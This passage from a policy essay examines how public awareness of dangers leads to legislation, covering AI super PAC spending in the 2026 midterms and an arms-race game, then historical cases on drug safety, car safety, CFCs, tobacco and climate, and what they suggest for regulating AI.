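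The figures for Colorado and Alabama are from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White puts the AI money behind Graham closer to $4.1 million.

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to the New York primary, where Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that he too campaigned on AI safety.

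After the primaries, both networks became cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews made the money an issue by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline," and she won. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The 2026 midterm results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans did badly generally that year, and PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory to frustration with Trump. A high success rate wouldn't show that the money helped, either, because a network can achieve one by backing favourites. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that candidates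 backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races.

Campaign money can also influence legislators it is never spent against, because they fear it could be. In the earlier example, the three worried legislators stayed silent partly because they feared attack ads. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress came from members' fear of them, and that the groups lost some of that influence when their biggest bet failed in public. Members who feared Leading the Future may likewise have become less afraid after South Carolina. Others may remember that Bores lost despite $15 million in support.

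### When a warning makes the prize look bigger

An official who hears that superintelligence could overpower any army may conclude that nobody should build it, or that their own country should build it first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Most members of Congress who talked about AI in the January 2026 survey brought up China.

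A simple game shows when a warning has this effect. Two governments each choose whether to race or to hold back. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If one government races, the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If both do, it is 35%, and each has an even chance of winning. Each government's average payoffs are:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
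|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 30 = −40 |
| Race | 10 − 30 = −20 | 0 − 35 = −35 |

Each government does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, its best choice is to race too, even though it thinks the race has a 35% chance of ending in catastrophe, because staying out would lower that risk by only five percentage points.

Awareness of the danger can change whether governments race. If both governments thought a lone racer ran only a 5% risk, each would race whatever the other did. At 30%, an agreement to hold back becomes stable, provided each can check on the other. But a warning can also make winning seem more valuable. If officials come to think that the winner gains 40 and the loser loses 40, racing alone is worth 40 − 30 = 10, and both will race again. The effect of a warning therefore depends on whether it changes their estimate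 of the danger or of the prize more.

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, calls it "pessimization" when a movement brings about the opposite of what it wants. He argues that people who warned about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. DeepMind's founders approached their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be prevented from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two founded OpenAI with several others that year.

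CeSIA's head accepts part of this argument but blames warnings that come without a specific request. By this account, the danger is smaller now because campaigners have measures ready for officials to adopt, such as the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This reply is reasonable for officials who have no plan of their own, but weaker for those who already want to win a race, since they can accept the warning and ignore the request. It is also impossible to say how much later the same companies would have appeared without warnings about AI. Computing power was getting cheaper, and Google would have wanted better AI anyway.

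### When one party owns the issue

A bill that needs four Republican senators, or 11, is much less likely to pass if regulating AI becomes a Democratic cause. If a campaign made ten Democratic senators more enthusiastic but put off two Republicans who might have voted yes, the bill would be further from passing, even though any count of worried members would go up.

There are signs of a split between the parties. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's scores for members of Congress, from 1 for AI sceptics to 5 for boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, though views on AI as a whole were mixed within both parties. White reports that a conservative AI group ran an advertisement in Kansas warning that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate AI "for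 their benefit". Sanders has since called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Republican voters who hear the case for regulation mostly from him receive an elite cue to reject it.

The scores suggest that the parties are far apart on data centres but not yet on everything else. Advocates who speak bluntly may therefore still have a good deal to lose on testing or liability, even though some of them reply that AI policy is already partisan and they have little left to lose.

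A party can sometimes pass a law alone. In December 2009 the Senate passed the bill that became the Affordable Care Act with 60 votes, none of them Republican. Neither party will have 60 senators in 2027. Partisanship is a much smaller obstacle in states where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office. Legislators there may even compete to look tougher on AI companies.

### Laws that miss

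The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in 1964 that some laws mainly reassure the public. Voters see that the government has acted and stop paying attention, while the companies concerned carry on much as before. An AI law could have this effect if it required developers to publish a safety policy but let them write and change it as they liked.

Other laws are binding but regulate the wrong thing. In 1991, after newspapers reported a series of dog attacks, the British Parliament rushed through a ban on pit bull terriers and other fighting dogs. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose over the following decades, and critics have long said the law should have regulated owners instead of breeds. An AI law could make a similar mistake by covering only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Developers learn to train more capable models with the same computing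 power, so in a few years a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

Legislators also tend to act on what upsets voters. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. People worried about electricity bills or noise would see this as democracy working properly, while people worried about extinction would see it as wasted public effort, because developers can build elsewhere.

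The best-known case against early regulation comes from Dean Ball, who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025. Ball takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously, but he thinks the urge to do something will produce bad rules that are hard to remove. He also thinks the US government is too incompetent and self-interested to be trusted with much power over AI, so he would want far stronger evidence of danger before it intervenes. Krehbiel's gridlock interval gives this argument some support, since a bad law could survive for years after most legislators regretted it.

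CeSIA's head replies that the disagreement is really about how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance that AI takes over is close to a coin toss, the danger of doing nothing is far greater than the danger of being stuck with a bad law. In symbols, an early law is worth passing if

d × H > L

where d is the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and L is the cost of being stuck with the law. If the risk is 45% and a law would cut it by a tenth, d is 4.5 percentage points. If the risk is 0.1%, the same proportional cut is worth 0.01 points, which is 450 times less.

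But this settles the argument only if the law would reduce the risk. A badly designed law might slow the most careful developers, or concentrate AI in the hands of a government that used it recklessly. Then d would be negative, and the more someone feared a catastrophe, the more they should oppose that law. People who think the danger is high therefore have reason to want good rules quickly, but also to check the details of any proposed law.

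Ball's position allows for some early measures. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, proposed that leading developers disclose more about their safety plans and their models' capabilities, and protect employees who report dangers. Ball could support this as a way to find out whether stronger rules were needed, while Kokotajlo could support it as a first step toward rules he already wanted. Kokotajlo later signed the September 2026 letter calling for binding standards.

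## Past dangers that led to law within a few years

The US Congress passed strict laws on drug safety in 1962 and car safety in 1966, with no votes against either on the final roll calls. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case a large industry had resisted regulation until shortly before. These are among the best examples of awareness of a danger quickly leading to law, but people had been working on all three problems for years before most of the public noticed.

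### A drug bill that began with prices

After a liquid medicine made with a solvent related to antifreeze killed more than 100 people, the US Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Companies didn't have to show that the drug worked, and approval was automatic if the FDA did nothing for 60 days.

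Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating the drug industry because of its prices. In December 1959 his subcommittee on monopoly began ten months of hearings on the industry. His staff compared what well-known drugs cost to make with what patients paid. According to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, a former drug company executive then surprised people at the hearings by saying that some of the industry's products didn't work.

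In 1961 Kefauver introduced S. 1552, a bill to make companies prove that their drugs worked and to weaken their patents so that rivals could sell the same drugs more cheaply. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House didn't support it at first. In early summer 1962, Kefauver's opponents in the Senate gutted the bill at a meeting he knew nothing about, as the reporter Morton Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*.

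### Thalidomide reaches the front page

Meanwhile, the FDA had been reviewing thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, which some women took for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science, and sent the application back as incomplete before the 60-day deadline. Merrell complained to her superior, who backed her.

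Late in 1961 a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States the following March. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen some of the babies in Europe, described them to FDA staff and later to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but the story did not spread.

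Kefauver's staff knew about Kelsey's part in it, and one of them took the story to the Washington Post. An editor there wanted an interviewer with a capacity for outrage, so he gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs. The article ran on 15 July 1962 under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Mintz reprints the headline and opening paragraphs in *Morton Mintz, NF '64*.

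The article's main effect was to make the danger common knowledge. Officials had known about the birth defects for months, and some members of Congress had heard about them from Taussig, but a senator could still assume that few voters knew. After newspapers across the country picked up the front-page story, every senator could assume that the other senators and voters had seen it.

On 1 August a Senate hearing revealed that Merrell had given doctors 2.5 million supposedly experimental thalidomide pills. More than 1,000 doctors had given them to patients, over 600 of whom were pregnant. About 17 babies in the United States had the characteristic birth defects, compared with 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide. Some of the US cases occurred because the parents had bought the drug abroad.

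The Senate passed Kefauver's bill by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, according to the Congressional Record (1962). The same day, the FDA warned that unlabelled thalidomide tablets were still in family medicine cabinets. Of the 1,168 doctors its inspectors had interviewed, 410 had made no effort to contact the patients they had given the drug to. The House accepted the final text by 347 to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the Post's story.

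After the Senate vote, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois said that men who had "openly and secretly" fought Kefauver were now siding with him and pretending they had always supported him. If Douglas was right, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of what senators privately thought. Before July, the industry and the medical profession put most of the pressure on doubtful senators, but by August a senator who voted no would have had to explain the vote to frightened parents.

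### What the scandal put into the law

*A Faded Passion?* (Scroop, 2007) shows that the main new requirement of the 1962 law, proof that a drug works, was in Kefauver's bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. So the requirement didn't come from the disaster, and it wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did work as a sedative. The existing safety law had already kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, with help from a stubborn official.

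The scandal was more closely connected to the rules on testing drugs on people. On the day of the vote, Senators Jacob Javits and John Carroll were still looking for a way to protect patients who didn't know they were part of an experiment. The final law required researchers to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. It also ended automatic approval, so the FDA had to approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

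Kefauver did not get most of the price measures he wanted. One of his amendments would have let the government make a company license a drug's patent to competitors if the drug sold for more than five times what it cost to make. Senator John McClellan warned that adding it might leave Congress with no drug bill at all that session, and the Senate rejected it. Public alarm about deformed babies made it hard to oppose a safety law but did not press senators to change patent rules.

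A contemporary article, Time's *Medicine* (1962), credited the law to the shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Scroop also finds it hard to imagine the law passing without the scandal, but warns against exaggerating how much the scandal shaped its content. The dates support both points. The bill was close to collapse in June and passed unanimously in August, but many of its provisions were more than a year old.

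Some critics still think the law was a panicked mistake. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it "knee-jerk legislation" and notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, so the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. This is a fair objection to relying on those tests, but a weaker one to requiring proof that drugs work, which senators had been arguing about since 1961.

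### Cars and the detectives

Engineers had known for years that better design could save lives in car crashes. From the 1940s Hugh DeHaven, who later ran a research programme at Cornell University, studied why some people survive violent impacts, and his work showed that injuries depend heavily on what passengers hit inside the vehicle. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with extra safety features. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), it sold poorly, and carmakers concluded that safety didn't sell.

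A House subcommittee also began hearings on car safety in 1956, but for years Congress passed only narrow measures. On the day of the Senate's drug vote in 1962, for instance, a committee sent the Senate a bill on brake fluid quality.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1959 | Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, publish separate articles arguing that carmakers could build much safer cars |
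| 22 March 1965 | A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, opens hearings on traffic safety |
| November 1965 | Nader publishes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticises General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair in particular |
| 10 February 1966 | Nader testifies to the subcommittee, and the next day two men follow him into a Senate building |
| 2 March 1966 | President Johnson proposes a bill that would allow the government to set car safety standards |
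| 9 March 1966 | General Motors admits that it had Nader investigated |
| 22 March 1966 | The company's president, James Roche, apologises at a televised hearing |
| 24 June 1966 | The Senate passes the bill, 76–0 |
| 31 August 1966 | The House accepts the final text, 365–0 |
| 9 September 1966 | Johnson signs the law |

Nader argued that drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should protect people when they did. The big carmakers blamed bad driving and poor roads. Road deaths were public knowledge. In his *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966), Johnson said that 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend, while 614 people had died on American roads. But crashes killed a few people at a time in thousands of places, and it was easy to blame each crash on a driver.

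The scandal gave people someone else to blame. Private detectives working for General Motors had asked Nader's friends and relatives why he wasn't married, and whether his Lebanese parentage meant he was antisemitic. A lawyer had told the lead detective that the company wanted "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". When Jerome Sonosky, Senator Ribicoff's chief counsel, heard that men had followed Nader into the building, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

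Sonosky's joke overstates the scandal's effect, because Congress would probably have passed some kind of car safety law in 1966 without it. Ribicoff's subcommittee had already been at work for almost a year, and it held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses in all, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Johnson had also proposed his own bill a week before General Motors admitted anything.

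The scandal more plausibly affected how strict the law was. Johnson's bill would have let the government decide whether to set any standards. Ribicoff wanted them to be compulsory, and the final law required the first ones by 31 January 1967, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. A trade newspaper wrote that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. But Democrats also held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers and were passing other consumer laws in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the scandal.

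As with the drug law, some opponents changed their minds after they had lost. A Ford vice-president who had spoken for the carmakers at the hearings called the result "constructive legislation". Robert Lutz, a car executive who disliked both Nader and the book, said 50 years later that there was "definitely a role for government in auto safety". He may have already thought so in 1966 or been persuaded by decades of selling cars under the rules.

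### Ozone: a ban on sprays, then a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the earth from that same light:

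Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone or identified a victim, and manufacturers called the theory unproven. But the story spread quickly in the United States, Congress held hearings before the end of the year, and many shoppers stopped buying sprays. In June 1975 a federal task force said that restrictions would probably be necessary unless new evidence removed the concern. The National Academy of Sciences largely confirmed the theory in 1976, and in March 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. A general act on toxic chemicals had already given it most of the power it needed, so it didn't need a new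 law. Sweden, Canada and Norway also restricted sprays, while the European Community adopted only a partial cut.

Public alarm probably mattered a good deal to the American ban on CFC sprays. But other propellants were cheap, and people could switch to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners had no easy replacement, and the government did not ban those uses. Once CFC sprays were off the shelves, Americans mostly stopped worrying about ozone, and world production of CFCs began rising again in the early 1980s.

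In March 1985, after years of talks, about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40% in about a decade. Neither the theory nor the computer models had predicted a loss that large.

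Governments then negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, with ten extra years for developing countries. They also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the rules by moving abroad. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988.

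### How much did the ozone hole matter?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research flights over Antarctica produced the strongest evidence that month, but the results came out two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole therefore had little direct influence on the talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the hole made negotiators more willing to act before they had proof, even though they officially set it aside.

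Litfin's account seems more realistic about how people think, but public alarm alone can't explain the treaty. Americans had been more concerned in the mid-1970s, and that concern produced only a ban on sprays. Britain and France signed in 1987 after years of resisting deep cuts, even though most of their voters weren't pressing them to sign.

Industry changed its position before the treaty. In September 1986 an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs said it would accept international limits, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, supported them too. The companies did this because they expected their own government to regulate them, partly because environmental lawyers had sued to make it do so, and they didn't want European competitors to escape the same rules. DuPont also hoped to sell replacements for CFCs.

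Replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators were not ready, however. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said they could be available in about five years if rules created a market for them. Existing substitutes had made the 1978 ban on sprays easier, but by 1987 the prospect of regulation was helping to create new ones. In early March 1988 DuPont was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

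American diplomacy probably had the most influence on the timing and size of the CFC cuts. The Reagan administration proposed phasing out almost all CFCs, and members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that refused to act. Some of Reagan's own officials objected. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was ridiculed nationwide after reports that he preferred hats and sunglasses to regulation. Reagan approved a strong negotiating position in June 1987.

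The United States also had unusually good reasons to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated a net gain of more than $1 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. These figures depend heavily on how economists value the lives of people not yet born, but even if the benefits were overstated tenfold, they would still have far exceeded the costs.

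Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996. This is evidence against the worry that a weak first law makes a stricter one harder to pass. The earlier Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but it gave governments regular meetings and a shared body of evidence. Governments could also see companies finding replacements for CFCs, which made further cuts cheaper.

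### The fast cases side by side

The table starts the clock at the first prominent official warning, which here means a congressional hearing or a government report.

| Case | First official warning to law | Visible victims | Text that was ready | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | 2 years 10 months, from Kefauver's hearings | Thousands of babies, few of them American | Kefauver's bill | Opposed the bill, but accepted safety rules more readily than price controls |
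| Cars, 1966 | 1 year 6 months from Ribicoff's hearings, or 10 years from the House hearings | About 50,000 deaths a year | Johnson's bill, which Congress strengthened | Opposed compulsory standards until late in the process |
| CFC sprays in the US, 1978 | 2 years 9 months, from the task force's report | None identifiable | An existing law on toxic chemicals | Divided, with cheap substitutes on sale |
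| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 12 years 3 months, from the same report | None identifiable | The Vienna Convention and an American proposal | American producers accepted limits a year before |

How quickly a danger led to law depends a good deal on the starting point. Cars are the fastest case if measured from Ribicoff, but among the slowest if measured from 1956. For AI, an equivalent starting point might be von der Leyen's and Sunak's speeches in autumn 2023, a little over three years ago.

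Visible victims seem to matter less than one might expect. Tens of thousands of people a year died on American roads for decades without a strong federal law, while governments limited CFCs without being able to name anyone the chemicals had harmed. The fast cases were more alike in their preparation. When attention arrived, somebody already had a draft text, or at least a legal power to use, as the theory of policy windows would predict. Kefauver and Ribicoff each had a subcommittee, a staff and a long record of testimony, so they could use a scandal within days.

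The rules also let each industry stay in business. Drug companies had to run better trials, carmakers had to fit safer steering columns, and DuPont replaced one product with another. Compulsory testing of AI models would similarly let companies keep selling, provided they first proved that their products met the required standard, as the 1962 drug law required of drug companies. AI companies would find a ban on superintelligence much harder to accept, because several of them exist largely to build it.

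### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each of these dangers had a measure that both sides could use. Carmakers disputed the causes of road deaths but not the number, and anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone. There is no agreed measure of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. The federal guidance of October 2026 offers a start by defining a "control incident", but a rising count of these incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that companies are using more of it, or that they are reporting more honestly.

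The drug and car laws also came after people had died or suffered lasting harm, and Congress could learn from those cases. If the first serious loss of control involved a superintelligence, legislators might have no chance to act afterwards. People who fear this think legislators should act on theory and early signs, as governments did with CFC sprays in 1978. Others expect AI's harms to arrive gradually, and think legislators will have time to see what goes wrong and write better rules. People survived the incidents of 2026 and learned from them, but the systems involved were far short of superintelligence, so those incidents don't settle the question.

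Rivalry between countries is probably the largest difference between AI and these past dangers. No government thought that a lead in thalidomide or CFCs would let it dominate the others. Trade rules could address worries about trade, and the Montreal Protocol included some. A government that thinks superintelligence would decide the next war has a reason to keep building it even if it believes the warnings, and restrictions on its rival's exports can't make up for losing that war. Compliance would also be harder to check, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or serve a shopping website, whereas a few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs in large chemical plants.

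### The dangers missing from the table

The table includes only cases that ended in law. Public attention usually came before the law in such cases, but this doesn't show that attention reliably produces laws, because the table leaves out cases where attention led to no law.

In a hypothetical set of 100 dangers, 40 alarm the public at some point. Strong laws follow 10 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, which never attract much notice. Public alarm then raises the chance of a strong law from 10% to 25%. A historian who studies only the 16 laws will see that most followed public alarm, but will miss the 30 of the 40 alarming dangers that didn't lead to one.

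The bias gets worse if people remember dramatic laws better than dull ones. Nader and Kelsey make better stories than a brake fluid standard does. The Big Ask, the campaign that preceded Britain's climate law, is well known among campaigners for a similar reason. A fairer test would choose dangers by how much they alarmed the public, without looking at what happened next, and then count how many led to a law.

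## Past dangers where wide awareness brought law late or not at all

Any test of whether wide awareness of a danger leads to law would have to include cigarettes, climate change and the nuclear arms race, all of which alarmed large numbers of Americans. Federal regulators got broad power over cigarettes 45 years after the surgeon general condemned them. Congress passed its first major climate law 57 years after scientists warned the president, then repealed much of it within three years. Congress never passed a binding nuclear freeze.

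### Cigarettes and the sale of doubt

On 11 January 1964 Surgeon General Luther Terry released a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. He chose a Saturday, partly so the story would fill the Sunday newspapers. In June the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, announced that it would make companies warn of death from cancer on every pack and in every advert.

Congress acted first, with a 1965 law that required a milder warning on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The law also barred the commission from requiring any warning in adverts for four years, and barred states from requiring different warnings on packs. The journalist Elizabeth Drew called it a quiet victory for the cigarette lobby.

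The companies had been preparing for more than a decade. In December 1953, after researchers gave mice cancer by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the biggest firms met in a New York hotel and hired a public relations company. The next month they ran an advert in more than 400 newspapers that denied there was proof that cigarettes caused cancer and promised to pay for research. Much of the research they funded looked into other possible causes of cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product."

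This is manufactured doubt, in which a company disputes in public what its own experts accept in private. It can work without persuading anyone that cigarettes are safe, by changing what people expect others to believe. In the earlier example, each of three worried legislators will back a bill only if they see a greater than 60% chance that both colleagues will join. If each thinks a colleague is 80% likely to join, they put the chance of both joining at 64%, and all three back the bill. If a campaign lowers the estimate for each colleague to 70%, the chance of both joining falls to 49% and none of them backs it, even though their own views of the danger haven't changed. Manufactured doubt also gives a legislator from a tobacco state something respectable to say, since asking for more research sounds prudent.

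But doubt explains only part of the delay. The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, yet federal regulation took another four decades. By the late 1960s, the difficulty was forming a coalition. About 42% of adults smoked in 1965, and legislators from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions in Congress. Tobacco companies also turned to disputing that nicotine was addictive, and in 1994 the heads of seven of them told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed it was not.

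In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes under its existing powers. In 1998 a tobacco bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the number needed to end debate. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim by five votes to four.

Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, after campaigners had spent decades asking for it and the biggest cigarette company, Philip Morris, had come to support it. Rivals complained that limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead, and called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law forbids the agency from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine. By the time it passed, taxes, lawsuits, local smoking bans and fear of cancer had already halved the smoking rate, to about a fifth of adults.

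### A warning in an appendix

Scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in November 1965, in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. They wrote that people were conducting "a vast geophysical experiment" by burning fossil fuels. They expected the air to hold about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. Their conclusions suggested looking into floating reflective particles, which might raise the share of sunlight that the earth reflects by 1% for about $500 million a year, but did not propose burning less coal or oil.

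Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls this appendix the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. It took up 23 pages of a 317-page report that also dealt with sewers, detergents and pesticides. When Johnson released the report, he promised to increase the number and quality of scientists working on pollution. His response was defensible, since the appendix also noted that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960 while carbon dioxide was rising.

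Climate change became common knowledge much later, in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to a Senate committee. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) said that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". The testimony made headlines around the world, according to Columbia Magazine. Within weeks, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush had promised international action if he became president. In 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty with voluntary goals.

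### Ninety-five votes to none

By 1997 governments were negotiating binding limits on emissions, but only for rich countries. In response, Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997). It advised against signing any agreement that set limits for rich countries without setting some for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force. The Senate agreed to it on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

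The two sponsors disagreed about the danger. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said the science was inconclusive and that nobody should negotiate a solution before confirming that there was a problem. Byrd said human activity was probably warming the earth, and that this was enough to justify "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted China and other developing countries to make binding commitments from the start, arguing that industry would otherwise move there. He acknowledged that senators who had signed the resolution might differ about the treaty, but told them that the resolution's final clause was "where we come together".

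Trade unions and manufacturers also united against the treaty. Hagel cited an estimate from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, that it would eliminate at least 1.25 million American jobs.

The vote made it common knowledge that a treaty which spared China could not win the 67 votes it needed. It did not show how many senators would have supported a better treaty. That December, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. *Kyoto Anniversary*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, calls this unsurprising given the resolution.

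### The bill the Senate never voted on

Congress next tried cap and trade, in which the government sets a shrinking limit on total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within it. Congress had already used this method in a 1990 law that aimed to halve emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The Sordid History of Congressional Acceptance and Rejection of Cap-and-Trade*, call that law a great success.

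Both presidential candidates in 2008 supported some form of cap and trade for carbon. A coalition of large companies and environmental groups published a blueprint in January 2009, and that June the House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it. In July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up looking for 60 votes.

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) attributes the climate bill's failure more to how campaigners had worked than to the recession or President Obama's lack of leadership, which many campaigners blamed. The same Congress had passed Obama's health law during that recession. The campaigners bargained with executives and legislators in Washington, while the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, sent angry voters to members' local meetings. Republicans who had once sponsored climate bills, such as John McCain, backed away. Political consultants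 told environmentalists to talk about green jobs and avoid mentioning global warming, much as some advisers on AI now avoid mentioning extinction. Skocpol, a political scientist, thought the consultants' advice was a mistake, and that campaigners needed to explain the danger plainly and build organisations across the country.

Better organising might still not have saved the climate bill. Skocpol accepts that its defeat was in one sense unsurprising, given the Senate's 60-vote rule and the Democrats from coal and oil states. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) adds that failure is the default outcome for any bill in Congress, so it is hard to tell from one defeat what the losers did wrong.

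### A law that one party passed and the other cut back

In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act with no Republican votes. They used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the law relied mainly on tax credits, grants and loans, and set no overall limit on emissions. Forecasters expected it to bring emissions at least 36% below their 2005 peak by the mid-2030s, according to Heatmap.

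Republicans used the same procedure in July 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), with no Democratic votes. The act rescinded most of the grant and loan programmes and began phasing out the credits for wind and solar power (Bermel 2026, *Glass Half Full*). Credits for some other sources, such as geothermal power, last until 2033.

The Trump administration also rolled back older rules. In February 2026 it revoked the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. In September it repealed limits on emissions from power plants. Climate Action Tracker's *USA* now projects that emissions in 2030 will be 20% to 25% below the 2005 level, and 14% to 15% higher than the group projected in 2024. *New Analysis Shows That After the OBBBA Most of the Power Sector's Clean Transition Still Stands* (Center on Global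 Energy Policy, 2026) gives a more optimistic outlook for electricity.

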